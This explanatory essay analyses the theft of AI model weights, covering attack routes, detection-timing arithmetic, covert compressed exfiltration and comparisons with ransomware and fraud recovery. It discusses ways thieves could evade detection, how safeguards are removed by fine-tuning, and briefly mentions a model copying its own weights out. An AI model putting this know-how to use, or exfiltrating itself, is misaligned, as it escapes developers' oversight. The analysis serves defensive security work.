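# What detecting AI model weight theft after exfiltration can and cannot protect

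## Model weights, how they are stolen and who would steal them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they hold nearly all of the model's abilities. A developer keeps them in files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them. Exfiltration means moving data out of a network without permission, and here it means copying weights to a place the thief controls. The developer still has its original and the model keeps serving customers, so there may be no visible sign of the theft for weeks. If the developer then discovers the theft, from an odd log entry or a tip from an intelligence agency, it can remove the intruder and change every password, but the thief still has the copy.

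Much depends on how usable the files are to an outsider, and on who the outsider is.

### What the files hold and what it takes to run them

A language model produces text by putting its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture sets which operations happen in which order, and the weights are numbers used in those operations. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is noise. Training gradually adjusts them using an enormous amount of text until the output becomes useful. The finished weights are therefore the product of what the developer spent on chips, data and research. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

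A thief avoids that expense. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes (a thousand tokens is about 750 words). The number of chips a thief has still limits how many people can use the model, from a few users with a handful of chips to a great many with a data centre.

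RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the best of their day, take up terabytes. For example, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. RAND counts this size as an advantage for the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document.

The large size of model weights may give defenders a modest advantage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of criminals and spies who used Claude models, describes a break-in at a technology provider in which affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data. In another of their intrusions, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The first case shows that criminals can steal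 a terabyte of data, but neither victim is described as an AI developer guarding a few known files, so the comparison with weight theft is limited.

Weight theft differs from distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Distillation produces an imitation and takes thousands of exchanges with the developer's service, where the developer can look for the pattern and close the accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies accused of copying Claude. Someone who steals the weights has the original model and can run it without further contact with the developer.

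Stealing access to a model is also different from stealing its weights. In spring 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets a program use a model over the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key gave them roughly two weeks' access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Late detection still worked because the contractors had taken no weights and were running the model on systems that Anthropic could cut them off from.

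A thief who has the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. Some of the safeguards that stop a commercial model from helping with a weapon or a break-in are outside the weights, in separate programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own report, points out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable, the public product, has broader classifiers, while Mythos is open only to invited organisations. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos as well. Other safeguards are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a comparatively short further round of training.

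### Routes to the weights

RAND identified 38 methods that could help an attacker steal a model's weights and grouped them into nine categories. Attackers can exploit holes in software, steal or guess credentials, or defeat the system that checks those credentials. They can look for a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. They can tamper with a supplier's equipment or code, tap a connection, walk into the building, or bribe or blackmail staff. The last category covers attacks specific to AI, such as a prompt that causes the machine running the model to execute the attacker's code. RAND also includes distillation in this category. Most of the methods are ordinary espionage or crime, and some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

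A real theft would combine several of them. In September 2026 the small security firm Hacktron AI showed how such a chain can begin at OpenAI. According to Sputnik's *White Hat Hackers Breached OpenAI Using Anthropic's Software* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Financial Times story, the testers started from a flaw related to an internal forum, broke into an employee's ChatGPT account and then reached the company's internal code. OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid them $6,500. The summary contains nothing about weights, and source code is a much easier target, but the steps are the kind RAND describes.

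Companies have to keep model weights on machines that serve the internet because customers expect the model to answer at any hour. Anthropic expects this exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from more providers, some of which have less mature security than others.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things, but they came to agree that insiders, who already have access, are a significant source of risk. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this filing and notes that Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from the American intelligence services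 in response.

### Who would want a copy

An extortionist has to reveal the theft to get paid. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal, labeled GTG-50020, who had taken about 26 gigabytes of data from an earlier victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or sale. The actor then planted malicious instructions in one AI vendor's automated testing environment, obtained the keys stored there, and went on to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed. Anthropic does not specify whether the actor wanted the weights or only the use of the model, but the case shows that at least one criminal thought an unreleased model was worth a campaign.

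Instead of demanding a ransom, a thief could sell the weights, but the market for them looks thin. Banerjee, who describes the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* as hastily written, supposes in it that a government might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but then doubts that one would. A buyer gains little from buying stolen weights if the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind.

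Competitors have less reason to steal a released model than an unreleased one. A rival could offer a stolen model to the public, but Banerjee thinks it would struggle to match the original company's prices without the same supply of chips and economies of scale. It would also learn little about how to build the next model, because weights reveal the architecture but not much of the research behind it. But suppose a company has an unreleased system that makes its AI research five times faster. A lagging rival that stole it could use it for its own research without selling access, and customers would see only that the rival had begun to catch up.

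According to the blogger's commentary on the August risk report, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more tempting as stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to obtain a model's abilities through ordinary access. The argument is plausible, and awkward for AI companies, because their success against one kind of copying would increase the incentive for another.

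A leaker wants to make the model public. Banerjee has in mind activists who believe that AI should be open, but an aggrieved employee could also leak a model for other reasons. The developer discovers the theft when everyone else does, and by then people are already downloading the files. According to RAND, securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is publicly available.

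States want most of what other thieves want, but they don't need customers or publicity, so they can keep the theft quiet. A government with its own chips could remove the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance, weapons research or breaking into other countries' networks. Anthropic's statement on open-weight models quotes Vice President Vance's claim that authoritarian regimes have already "stolen and used AI to strengthen their military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities". Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen American model, because admitting the theft would harm it diplomatically. If that is right, the thieves with the most dangerous uses for the weights are also the least likely to reveal the theft.

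Finally, a model might steal its own weights. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights to machines outside its developer's control, among the routes to serious harm.

How useful it is to discover a theft late depends on who the thief is. A company that stole from a competitor has assets, staff and customers within reach of a court. An extortionist will already have told the victim about the theft. A state may keep using the model even if the discovery embarrasses it.

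### How well the leading companies guard their weights

The usual scale comes from the RAND study, which sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill, from amateurs to the most elaborate operations of the most capable states. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to hold off each category in turn. The requirements for each level draw on interviews with 32 experts and on specialists' scores for every line of attack, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5, for each category of attacker. A countermeasure goes into the lowest level at which the attack it blocks scores above 1. Eight of the 38 lines of attack scored 1 for the three weaker categories but higher for at least one of the two stronger ones, which partly explains why SL4 and SL5 require so much more than SL3. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed less about the strongest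 attackers than about the weaker ones.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the finding in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, but could not independently verify it. A company at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal syndicates and other non-state groups, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that it cannot count on keeping out a government's hackers. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Improving security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access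 to sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that such measures could slow the companies' work on new models.

Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise grade, since an outsider can miss defences as easily as weaknesses, but it matters less to whether Anthropic could stop a state. Anthropic had already said in its August report that its current protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer meets that standard. The remaining dispute is about how well these companies would do against a capable criminal, since neither side maintains that Anthropic could reliably stop a determined government.

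The same Reuters story carried a New York Times report that hackers with ties to China are suspected of using an AI hacking tool called Artex to breach several American agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. Reuters could not verify that report either, and China has historically denied such allegations. If the report is right, organisations with far longer experience of foreign spies than any AI company have failed to keep hackers out.

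The security reviews found vulnerabilities, but neither their published accounts nor the relevant parts of Anthropic's 2026 reports on misuse and risk contain a confirmed case of an outsider taking a frontier model's weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. The known losses are leaks. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked irretrievably, and it cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

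The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, which would be ample time to copy a few terabytes.

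## When an alarm comes early enough to stop a copy

An alarm prevents the theft of a model only if the company can cut the connection before a usable copy has left. People who guard nuclear material have a standard way to calculate whether an alarm comes early enough to stop a physical theft. For weights, the answer depends heavily on the copy time, roughly the size of the files divided by the speed of the connection.

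### Timely detection at nuclear sites

A nuclear site relies on sensors to alert the guards and on walls and doors to delay an intruder until they arrive. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, combined these elements in a method for estimating the chance that guards interrupt an intruder in time. The method could run on a hand-held programmable calculator. Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory where Bennett worked, was still teaching a simplified version thirty years later in its international training course (*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, 2007).

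The course is based on a principle called timely detection, which means that guards must learn of an intruder early enough to respond before the intruder finishes. To check this, an analyst lists the steps on the intruder's path and estimates how long each would take and how likely a sensor there is to detect the intruder. The analyst then works backwards from the end, adding up the delays until the total exceeds the response time. The last sensor before that place is the critical detection point, because any later alarm would leave the guards too little time to respond.

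Suppose the detectors up to the critical detection point catch the intruder with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ. The intruder has to slip past every one of them, so the chance of interruption is 1 minus the product of the chances of a miss:

chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

In Sandia's example, a saboteur wants to destroy a pump at a site where the guards need 120 seconds to respond. The fence sensor has a 10% chance of detecting the saboteur, and the outer door sensor has a 60% chance. Both alarms would come in time, because after passing the outer door the saboteur still needs 224 seconds to break through a wall and an inner door and destroy the pump. The chance of interruption is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.64. Staff also have a 70% chance of hearing the saboteur break through the wall, but Sandia assumes that detection comes at the end of each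 step. Only 104 seconds remain once the saboteur is through the wall, so the guards would arrive 16 seconds late. The inner door sensor has a 90% chance of detection and the loss of the pump is certain to be noticed, but both detections come even later, so they don't raise the chance of interruption.

Sandia then cuts the response time to 40 seconds, adds 30 seconds to the time it takes to destroy the pump, and improves the sensor on the outer door. The alarms at the wall and the inner door now also count, and the figure rises to 0.9973.

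A thief also has to escape, which gives the guards more time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a set of training slides, includes an example in which an armed team steals highly enriched uranium. The team needs 155 seconds to climb in, grab two containers and escape, and the guards need 140 seconds to reach the building. The sensor on the building's door is very likely to go off, but by then the thieves need only 100 more seconds, and the slides rate the whole system "very low". The recommended upgrades are cameras, a second hardened door and restraints on the containers. With these, the theft takes 240 seconds, 160 of them after the door alarm, so the rating rises to "very high". The guards still need 140 seconds to arrive, but the cameras help them recognise the attack and the thieves have more left to do when the alarm sounds.

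Someone stealing weights over a network gets them out by copying them, so slowing the copying delays the thief, just as the second door and the restraints do.

Two details of the nuclear method also matter for computer networks. First, Sandia counts an alarm only once staff have correctly recognised it as an intrusion, so an alert that an analyst wrongly dismisses is a miss. Second, an intruder who knows the site will try to stay hidden before the critical detection point and hurry after it, when being seen no longer matters much. A large, conspicuous transfer can therefore be a sensible way to end a weight theft, if the thief can finish before anyone is able to react.

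### Schwartau's rule

A related rule in computer security, from the security writer Winn Schwartau, is that a system is secure if P > D + R, where P is protection time, D is detection time and R is reaction time. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) dates the idea to 1999 and defines P as the time an attacker needs to carry out the attack, D as the time the defender needs to discover it, and R as the time the defender then needs to make the system safe again.

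Schwartau doubts that anyone can say how long a firewall or a password will hold, and therefore suggests setting P to zero. The exposure time, during which an intruder can move freely through the network, is then D + R. In one example, a detection system notices an attack in 10 seconds. The person on duty gets the message after two minutes, takes five more to reach a place where they can act, and fixes the problem in another two. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and Schwartau asks administrators how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

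How much of a model's weights can be copied before an alarm depends on the connection speed and how long the alarm takes. In 9 minutes and 10 seconds, nearly 690 gigabytes could leave over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, more than two-thirds of a one-terabyte model. Over a connection a hundredth as fast, less than 7 gigabytes could leave in the same time.

The same arithmetic means that setting P to zero is too pessimistic here. A developer may not know how long its outer defences will hold, but it can calculate a minimum copy time from the size of its files and the speed of its connections. Schwartau's rule is also cruder than Sandia's formula because it treats the detection time as known, while real detectors sometimes miss an attack altogether.

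There is little good data on how P and D compare in practice. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of 5,856 breaches and found 1,795 that involved hacking or malware. Only five of those records included an exact time from the break-in to the first loss of data, ranging from two days to two months. Four of the five also included an exact time to discovery, which was longer than the time to data loss in every case. The researchers call this a very preliminary approximation, which seems right given only five incidents.

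### An example with model weights

Suppose a company guards a one-terabyte model and needs an hour after an alarm to stop the transfer. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

The other figures in this example are invented. The thief breaks in, takes three days to reach the weights and then spends three hours getting ready to copy them. The company has four chances to notice.

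| Detector | Chance of catching the thief | Time left if copying takes 13 minutes | Time left if copying takes 22 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the network | 0.3 | about 3 days | about 4 days |
| Access to the weights | 0.4 | about 3 hours | about 25 hours |
| Start of copying | 0.5 | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Log review after the copy | 0.99 | none | none |
| **Chance of stopping the theft** | | **0.58** | **0.79** |

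On the fast connection, only the first two detectors give the company the hour it needs to act, so the chance of stopping the theft is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58. An alarm at the start of copying doesn't help because the thief finishes 47 minutes before the company can act. The log review is almost certain to find the theft, but it doesn't raise the chance of stopping it. With all four detectors, the company would learn of 99.8% of such thefts but fail to prevent 42% of them.

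On the slow connection, an alarm at the start of copying leaves enough time to stop the copy. This raises the chance of stopping the theft to 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.79, although the detector is no better than before. The company could get the same result on the fast connection if it could cut that connection within ten minutes of an alarm. If it takes an hour to respond, the detector at the start of copying helps only when the connection is slower than about 2.2 gigabits a second.

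An hour may be optimistic, especially at night. According to Schwartau, notifying the people responsible can alone take as long as 64 hours, about the length of a weekend. With that delay, only the alarm at entry would come in time in this example, and the chance of stopping the theft would drop to 0.3 on either connection. Thieves seem to take advantage of such delays. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases by the security company Sophos, found that 79% of data thefts took place outside business hours.

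Even the 0.58 depends on favorable assumptions. The formula multiplies the chances of a miss, which is correct only if the detectors fail independently, and a thief with a stolen administrator's account might fool several of them at once. If every thief who got past the second detector also got past the first, the two together would catch only 40%. Sandia also judges a site by its weakest path, and an employee who already has access to the weights might set off neither of the first two alarms. Against that employee, the company's chance would be zero on the fast connection and 0.5 on the slow one. The figure also assumes that cutting the connection ends the theft, but a network intruder with a second way out could carry on. Sandia accounts for this kind of failure by multiplying the chance of interrupting an intruder by the chance of then overpowering them.

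Intruders usually have much longer than either copy time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the incidents that Google's security consultancy investigated in 2025. Intruders were inside a network for a median of 14 days before the victim found out, up from 11 the year before. That is about fifteen times as long as a 22-hour copy. The median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393. Sophos, most of whose cases come from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, reports a median of only three days, but data still left nearly two hours before detection. These medians count from the break-in, when the thief may be a long way from the weights, and they leave out every intrusion that nobody discovered. They don't measure how well a developer's own alarms would work, but they suggest that a company that doesn't monitor the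 weights themselves will often find the intruder too late.

### Thefts that take months

If the company caps how much data can leave and inspects what does, a thief has to send the weights out a little at a time, disguised as ordinary traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of how long this would take and how likely it would be to succeed.

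They start with a thief who has already broken into a server that runs the model for customers and can read the weights. The copy time in days, T, is the size of the compressed files divided by the amount of data the thief can send out covertly each day. The company has the same probability, p, of detecting the thief on any given day. The theft succeeds if the company detects nothing before the last of the data has left:

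chance of success = (1 − p)ᵀ

The paper's example is a model about the size assumed for GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights that fill 3.6 terabytes. If the service sends its users only text, their inputs allow the thief to copy at most 600 megabytes a day. Copying the full files would take 6,000 days, or more than sixteen years. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, the thief would have about a 0.2% chance of success. If the thief first shrinks the files 32-fold, the copy takes about 188 days and the chance of success rises to 83%.

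The daily allowance matters as much as the size of the files. For a service that also sends each user an image a day, the same inputs give a copying time of about 118 days for the full files and less than four days for the compressed ones.

These results are very sensitive to the 0.1% daily chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues describe as highly situational. At that rate, half of all intruders would still be undetected after almost two years. If the daily chance were 1%, the thief with compressed files would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%. Mandiant's median detection time of 122 days for espionage corresponds to a daily chance of about 0.57%, which would give the thief a 34% chance of success. That median probably overstates the defender's chances because it includes only spies who were caught. A well-run AI company's true rate could be higher or lower than any of these,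 so the 83% is best read as an illustration of how much file size matters.

Some of the other assumptions favour the thief. The figure of 600 megabytes a day is an upper limit, based on the largest number of accounts that Brown and colleagues think a thief could use without arousing suspicion. In their model, sending more data does not make detection more likely, although in practice it probably would. The model also leaves out security features built into the chips and the computing needed to shrink the files on the company's own servers, which the company might notice.

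Other assumptions favour the company. Brown and colleagues treat a theft as having failed the moment anyone detects it, which assumes the company responds instantly. This matters little if copying takes six months, but it would matter if copying took an hour. They also exclude thieves with physical access, who could carry the weights out on a drive without using the network.

It is also unclear how well a model would perform after a 32-fold reduction. Brown and colleagues compressed small models, then trained them further to repair the damage. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge before compression, 54.9% after a reduction of about 14-fold, and 48.4% after about 28-fold. Guessing would score about 25%. A model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, after a reduction of only about 11-fold, but it received a twentieth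 as much repair training. Measurements of a 70-billion-weight model suggest that larger models may be easier to shrink, but Brown and colleagues did not run full tests of that model's abilities, and frontier models are larger still.

A thief could also shorten the copy by compressing the files first. In the earlier example, slowing the connection to 100 megabits a second stretched the copy to 22 hours. If the thief could shrink the terabyte 32-fold before sending it, the copy would take only 42 minutes on the same connection. The company, which takes an hour to respond, would again be too slow to stop the copy after an alarm at its start, and its chance of stopping the theft would fall from 0.79 back to 0.58. A company that calculates copy time from the full size of its files may therefore greatly overestimate how long it has to respond. However, compressing the files would also take time,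 which gives the company another opportunity to notice the thief.

### What an incomplete copy is worth

The deadline so far has been the moment the last byte is copied, which assumes that a thief with 99% of a model has nothing. Brown and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat a partial copy as far less valuable than a full one. There is good reason to think so, because a language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. If some layers are missing, the later ones receive input they were never trained to handle.

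Brown and colleagues did not test the assumption directly, but two of their experiments are relevant to it. In one, they took a layer from a model with 1.5 billion weights, fitted it into a smaller related model and recovered useful weights after only tens of training steps. In the other, they found it much harder to relearn the whole model in one go from separately recovered layers. A single layer can evidently be useful to someone who already has a working model to put it in. A thief with half of a frontier model has no such model, unless a similar open model could supply the missing half, which nobody has shown.

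In the other experiment, a control, Brown and colleagues gave a model with random weights the same repair training as the compressed models, and it did no better than guessing. The repair training, which used about 0.01% as much data as the original training, could only restore abilities that had survived in a damaged copy. A copy missing 5% of its weights would presumably be much closer to the compressed models than to the random one, but how much training it would need is unknown. On this evidence, a complete copy of reduced quality is probably worth more to a thief than an exact copy of half the files.

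An interrupted thief also keeps any weights already copied out. Someone with 95% of a model needs only the remaining 5%, and might take it months later by another route. Brown and colleagues examined a defence in which the company regularly rewrites the weights so that the model behaves exactly as before but pieces taken at different times no longer fit together. They found that a thief could undo the rewriting, so this defence is not enough by itself.

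How much this matters depends on the speed of the connection. If the company takes an hour to respond to an alarm at the start of copying, a thief on the 100-megabit connection copies 45 gigabytes, or 4.5% of the uncompressed terabyte, which is probably worth very little. On the 10-gigabit connection, the thief copies everything. At 1 gigabit a second, the full copy takes a little over two hours, and the thief has 45% of it by the time the company cuts the connection. That alarm was in time by Sandia's definition, but if 45% of the model turned out to be useful, the critical detection point would have been earlier. A cautious company would therefore compare its response time with the time needed to copy the smallest part of the model that it is unwilling to lose.

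## Why stolen money and locked files can be recovered but copied weights cannot

A company that doesn't stop thieves from copying its model weights in time is worse off than most victims of computer crime. Victims of ransomware, payment fraud and credential theft often learn of the attack only after it has succeeded, but many still repair most of the damage. Some restore what they lost from a backup. Others recover because the thief still depends on a bank that can block the payment or a login system that can reject the stolen password. A developer whose weights have been copied still has its own files, so a backup doesn't help, and the thief can run the model without relying on anyone who could block it.

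### Locked files

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. The attacker holds the key and demands money for it. The victim still has the scrambled files on their own disks but cannot use them without the key.

Many victims discover the attack when they find the ransom note. They then disconnect the infected machines, clean them and restore the files from backups or pay for the decryption key. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. The attackers encrypted data at 1,214 of them. Of these, 66% used backups to recover data and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Some did both, and only 2% got nothing back.

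The other 98% include organisations that recovered only some of their files. Recovery cost an average of $1.7 million, not counting any ransom. Recovery also depends on preparation, because an attacker who can reach the backups will encrypt them too. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, therefore advises companies to keep backups offline or at another site, in a form that nobody can alter or delete.

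An early alarm still helps. According to Sophos, attackers encrypted data in 50% of cases when the victim's firewall detected the attack before the ransomware ran, 65% when it detected the attack afterwards, and 71% when it never did. Companies with good firewalls probably have better defences in general, so the alarm may not explain the whole difference. But even companies that learned too late could usually get files back.

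### Stolen payments

In a typical payment fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier or a lawyer and persuades the victim to wire money to the wrong account. The money in that account is an entry in a bank's records. To spend it, the criminal needs the bank to allow a withdrawal or another transfer, and the bank can refuse.

A victim who notices the fraud should ask their own bank to recall the transfer and file a complaint with the FBI. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes what happens next. If the case meets the criteria, a recovery team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. If the thief has already moved the money to a second account, the team can request a freeze there too. For transfers abroad, the team works with foreign police and with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

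In 2025 the FBI started this process in 3,900 cases, in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad.

One couple buying a home in August 2025 sent more than $449,000 to someone posing as their attorneys. They reported the fraud to their bank, but their real attorneys could not reach the receiving bank. When the FBI asked that bank to freeze the money, the full amount was still in the account.

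An earlier case shows how a freeze can also protect the next victim. In March 2025, a buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had it frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the freeze and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

Frozen money does not always return to its owner. Since 2015, FinCEN has helped stop $1.8 billion sent abroad and recover over $1 billion (FinCEN, 2026). The FBI's 58% also leaves out every fraud for which the FBI did not start the process, so it overstates an ordinary victim's chances. Indonesia has had much less success, with authorities saving only about 10% of the money that victims reported losing, according to VOI's *Financial Fraud Mode Is Increasing* (2025).

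Many recovery attempts fail because victims report the fraud too late. An Indonesian official told reporters that 83% of victims waited more than 12 hours, by which time the money had moved to other accounts. FinCEN is most likely to recover money when victims report a transfer within 72 hours. Matt O'Neill, a former US Secret Service official, recalls in *Wire transfer fraud recovery* (Adams, 2021) that the success rate fell to "the low single digits" after 24 hours. The company that published his account sells fraud recovery services and benefits from a sense of urgency, but by all three accounts the chances fall within days.

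A victim of payment fraud can therefore discover the theft after the transfer and still have time to recover the money. Security planners at nuclear sites call the last point at which detection leaves enough time to respond the "critical detection point". For payment fraud, it comes some hours or days after the money has left, but for weights it comes before the copy is complete.

Stolen money is also easier to recover because moving it doesn't create a second copy. If a thief transfers $1 million to another account, the money leaves the first account, and freezing the second can catch all of it. Sending weights to another computer leaves a copy on the first. Even if the developer managed to lock the second computer, the thief could still use any copy the developer hadn't found.

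Stolen money becomes much harder to recover once the thief no longer needs a bank, because a bank can refuse to transfer it. Adams warns that recovery is nearly impossible after a thief converts the money to cryptocurrency.

### Stolen keys

A thief who steals a password or cryptographic key takes a copy, just as a thief of weights does. The owner cannot erase the thief's copy. But a password or key is useful only while some system accepts it, and whoever runs that system can revoke it by making the system reject it.

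The 2011 theft from the security company RSA is a large example. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a number which changes every 30 seconds. An employee logging in to a company network types this number along with a password. eWEEK's *RSA warns SecurID customers of data breach* reported about 40 million tokens in use in 2009, in more than 25,000 organisations. Each token calculates its numbers from its own secret value, called a seed, and the employer's login server does the same calculation with the same seed. Anyone else with the seed could work out the numbers too.

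In March 2011 intruders got into RSA's systems. RSA's executive chairman told the House intelligence committee that the company had discovered the attack in progress (Coviello, 2011, *Written Testimony*). The intruders still took information about SecurID. RSA did not disclose exactly what they took, but Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* reported that many security experts suspected it included the tokens' seeds. Nobody can change the seed in an existing token, so a customer whose seed has leaked needs a new token.

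RSA disclosed the theft on 17 March and advised customers on how to protect themselves. On 21 May attackers used the stolen information against the defence company Lockheed Martin, as RSA later confirmed. Coviello did not offer new tokens to "virtually every customer we have" until June, according to *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011), an AFP report.

In practice, the offer was narrower. SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011) explains that the replacements were mainly for customers protecting company networks and intellectual property. RSA offered banks and others with many scattered consumers extra checks on risky logins instead. RSA's parent company, EMC, recorded a $66.3 million charge for the expanded programme.

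Lockheed Martin stopped the intrusion, then replaced 45,000 tokens, reset every password and added another step to remote logins, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. The thieves may still have the old seeds, but Lockheed's servers no longer accept numbers calculated from them.

By October, Coviello knew of only one attack on another organisation that had involved the stolen information, and that attack had failed. This is the company's own account and covers only what it had learned, while Channel Insider also linked the theft to attacks on other defence contractors. Still, the response worked for Lockheed months after the theft.

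Revoking a stolen key does not undo what a thief has already done with it. If the Lockheed intruders had copied weapon designs in May, issuing new tokens in June would not have brought the designs back. Likewise, if the contractors who ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a stolen API key had instead used a stolen key to download the weights, they would still have had a working model after the key was cancelled.

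### Copied weights

A developer whose weights are copied loses exclusive control over the model, and perhaps its lead over competitors. If the developer learns of the theft only after the weights have been copied, the usual response to a break-in can help protect its next model but can't secure the one already taken.

The remedies for stolen money and locked files don't work for copied weights. Backups restore files the owner has lost, but the developer still has the weights. A bank can block a transfer of stolen money because the thief can't move it without the bank, but a thief with their own chips can run the weights without anyone's help. Ordinary weights have no login, so they work the same on a spy's computer as on the developer's, unless the files are encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key.

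The developer could persuade a court to order a company to stop using the weights, but the order would work only if the company obeyed it. A bank can freeze a thief's account without the thief's cooperation.

Like copied weights, stolen medical records and engine designs stay useful to a thief who has no permission to use them. The closest comparison is therefore ransomware attacks in which the criminals copy the victim's data before locking it.

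### Paying a thief to delete a copy

These attacks can cause both kinds of loss at once. In the survey by Sophos, attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, and in 16% of all cases they also stole it, so nearly three in ten victims with locked files had data stolen too. Criminals do both because backups have weakened the threat of locking files. A company that can restore its own files may still pay to keep strangers from reading them.

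The February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes payments for a large part of the American health system, shows that a company can recover from having its files locked. According to Digital Health Insights' *Congress interrogates UnitedHealth CEO over Change Healthcare cyberattack*, the ransomware also hit the company's backups, especially those outside the cloud. That slowed recovery, but UnitedHealth restored the services over the following months.

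It could not do the same for the copied data. RISE Health's *UnitedHealth CEO says the company paid $22M ransom to protect patient data* reports that Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told senators the company had paid $22 million in Bitcoin to try to protect patients' information. The theft might have affected a "substantial proportion of people in America".

The money went to BlackCat, a group that supplied ransomware to partners who carried out the break-ins. According to Krebs on Security's *BlackCat Ransomware Group Implodes After Apparent $22M Payment by Change Healthcare* (2024), the partner in this attack complained that BlackCat had kept the whole payment, and claimed to still have the data. In April another group, RansomHub, demanded money for what it said was the same data. Some researchers doubted this at first. *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware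 attack raises more questions than answers* (2024) criticised RansomHub for dodging simple questions and saw no reason for a victim to trust it to delete anything. But IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment* reports that RansomHub did leak at least some of the stolen data.

UnitedHealth had paid BlackCat for a promise to delete the stolen files, but BlackCat's former partner had no reason to honor it. The partner could have kept a copy even if BlackCat had deleted every file it held.

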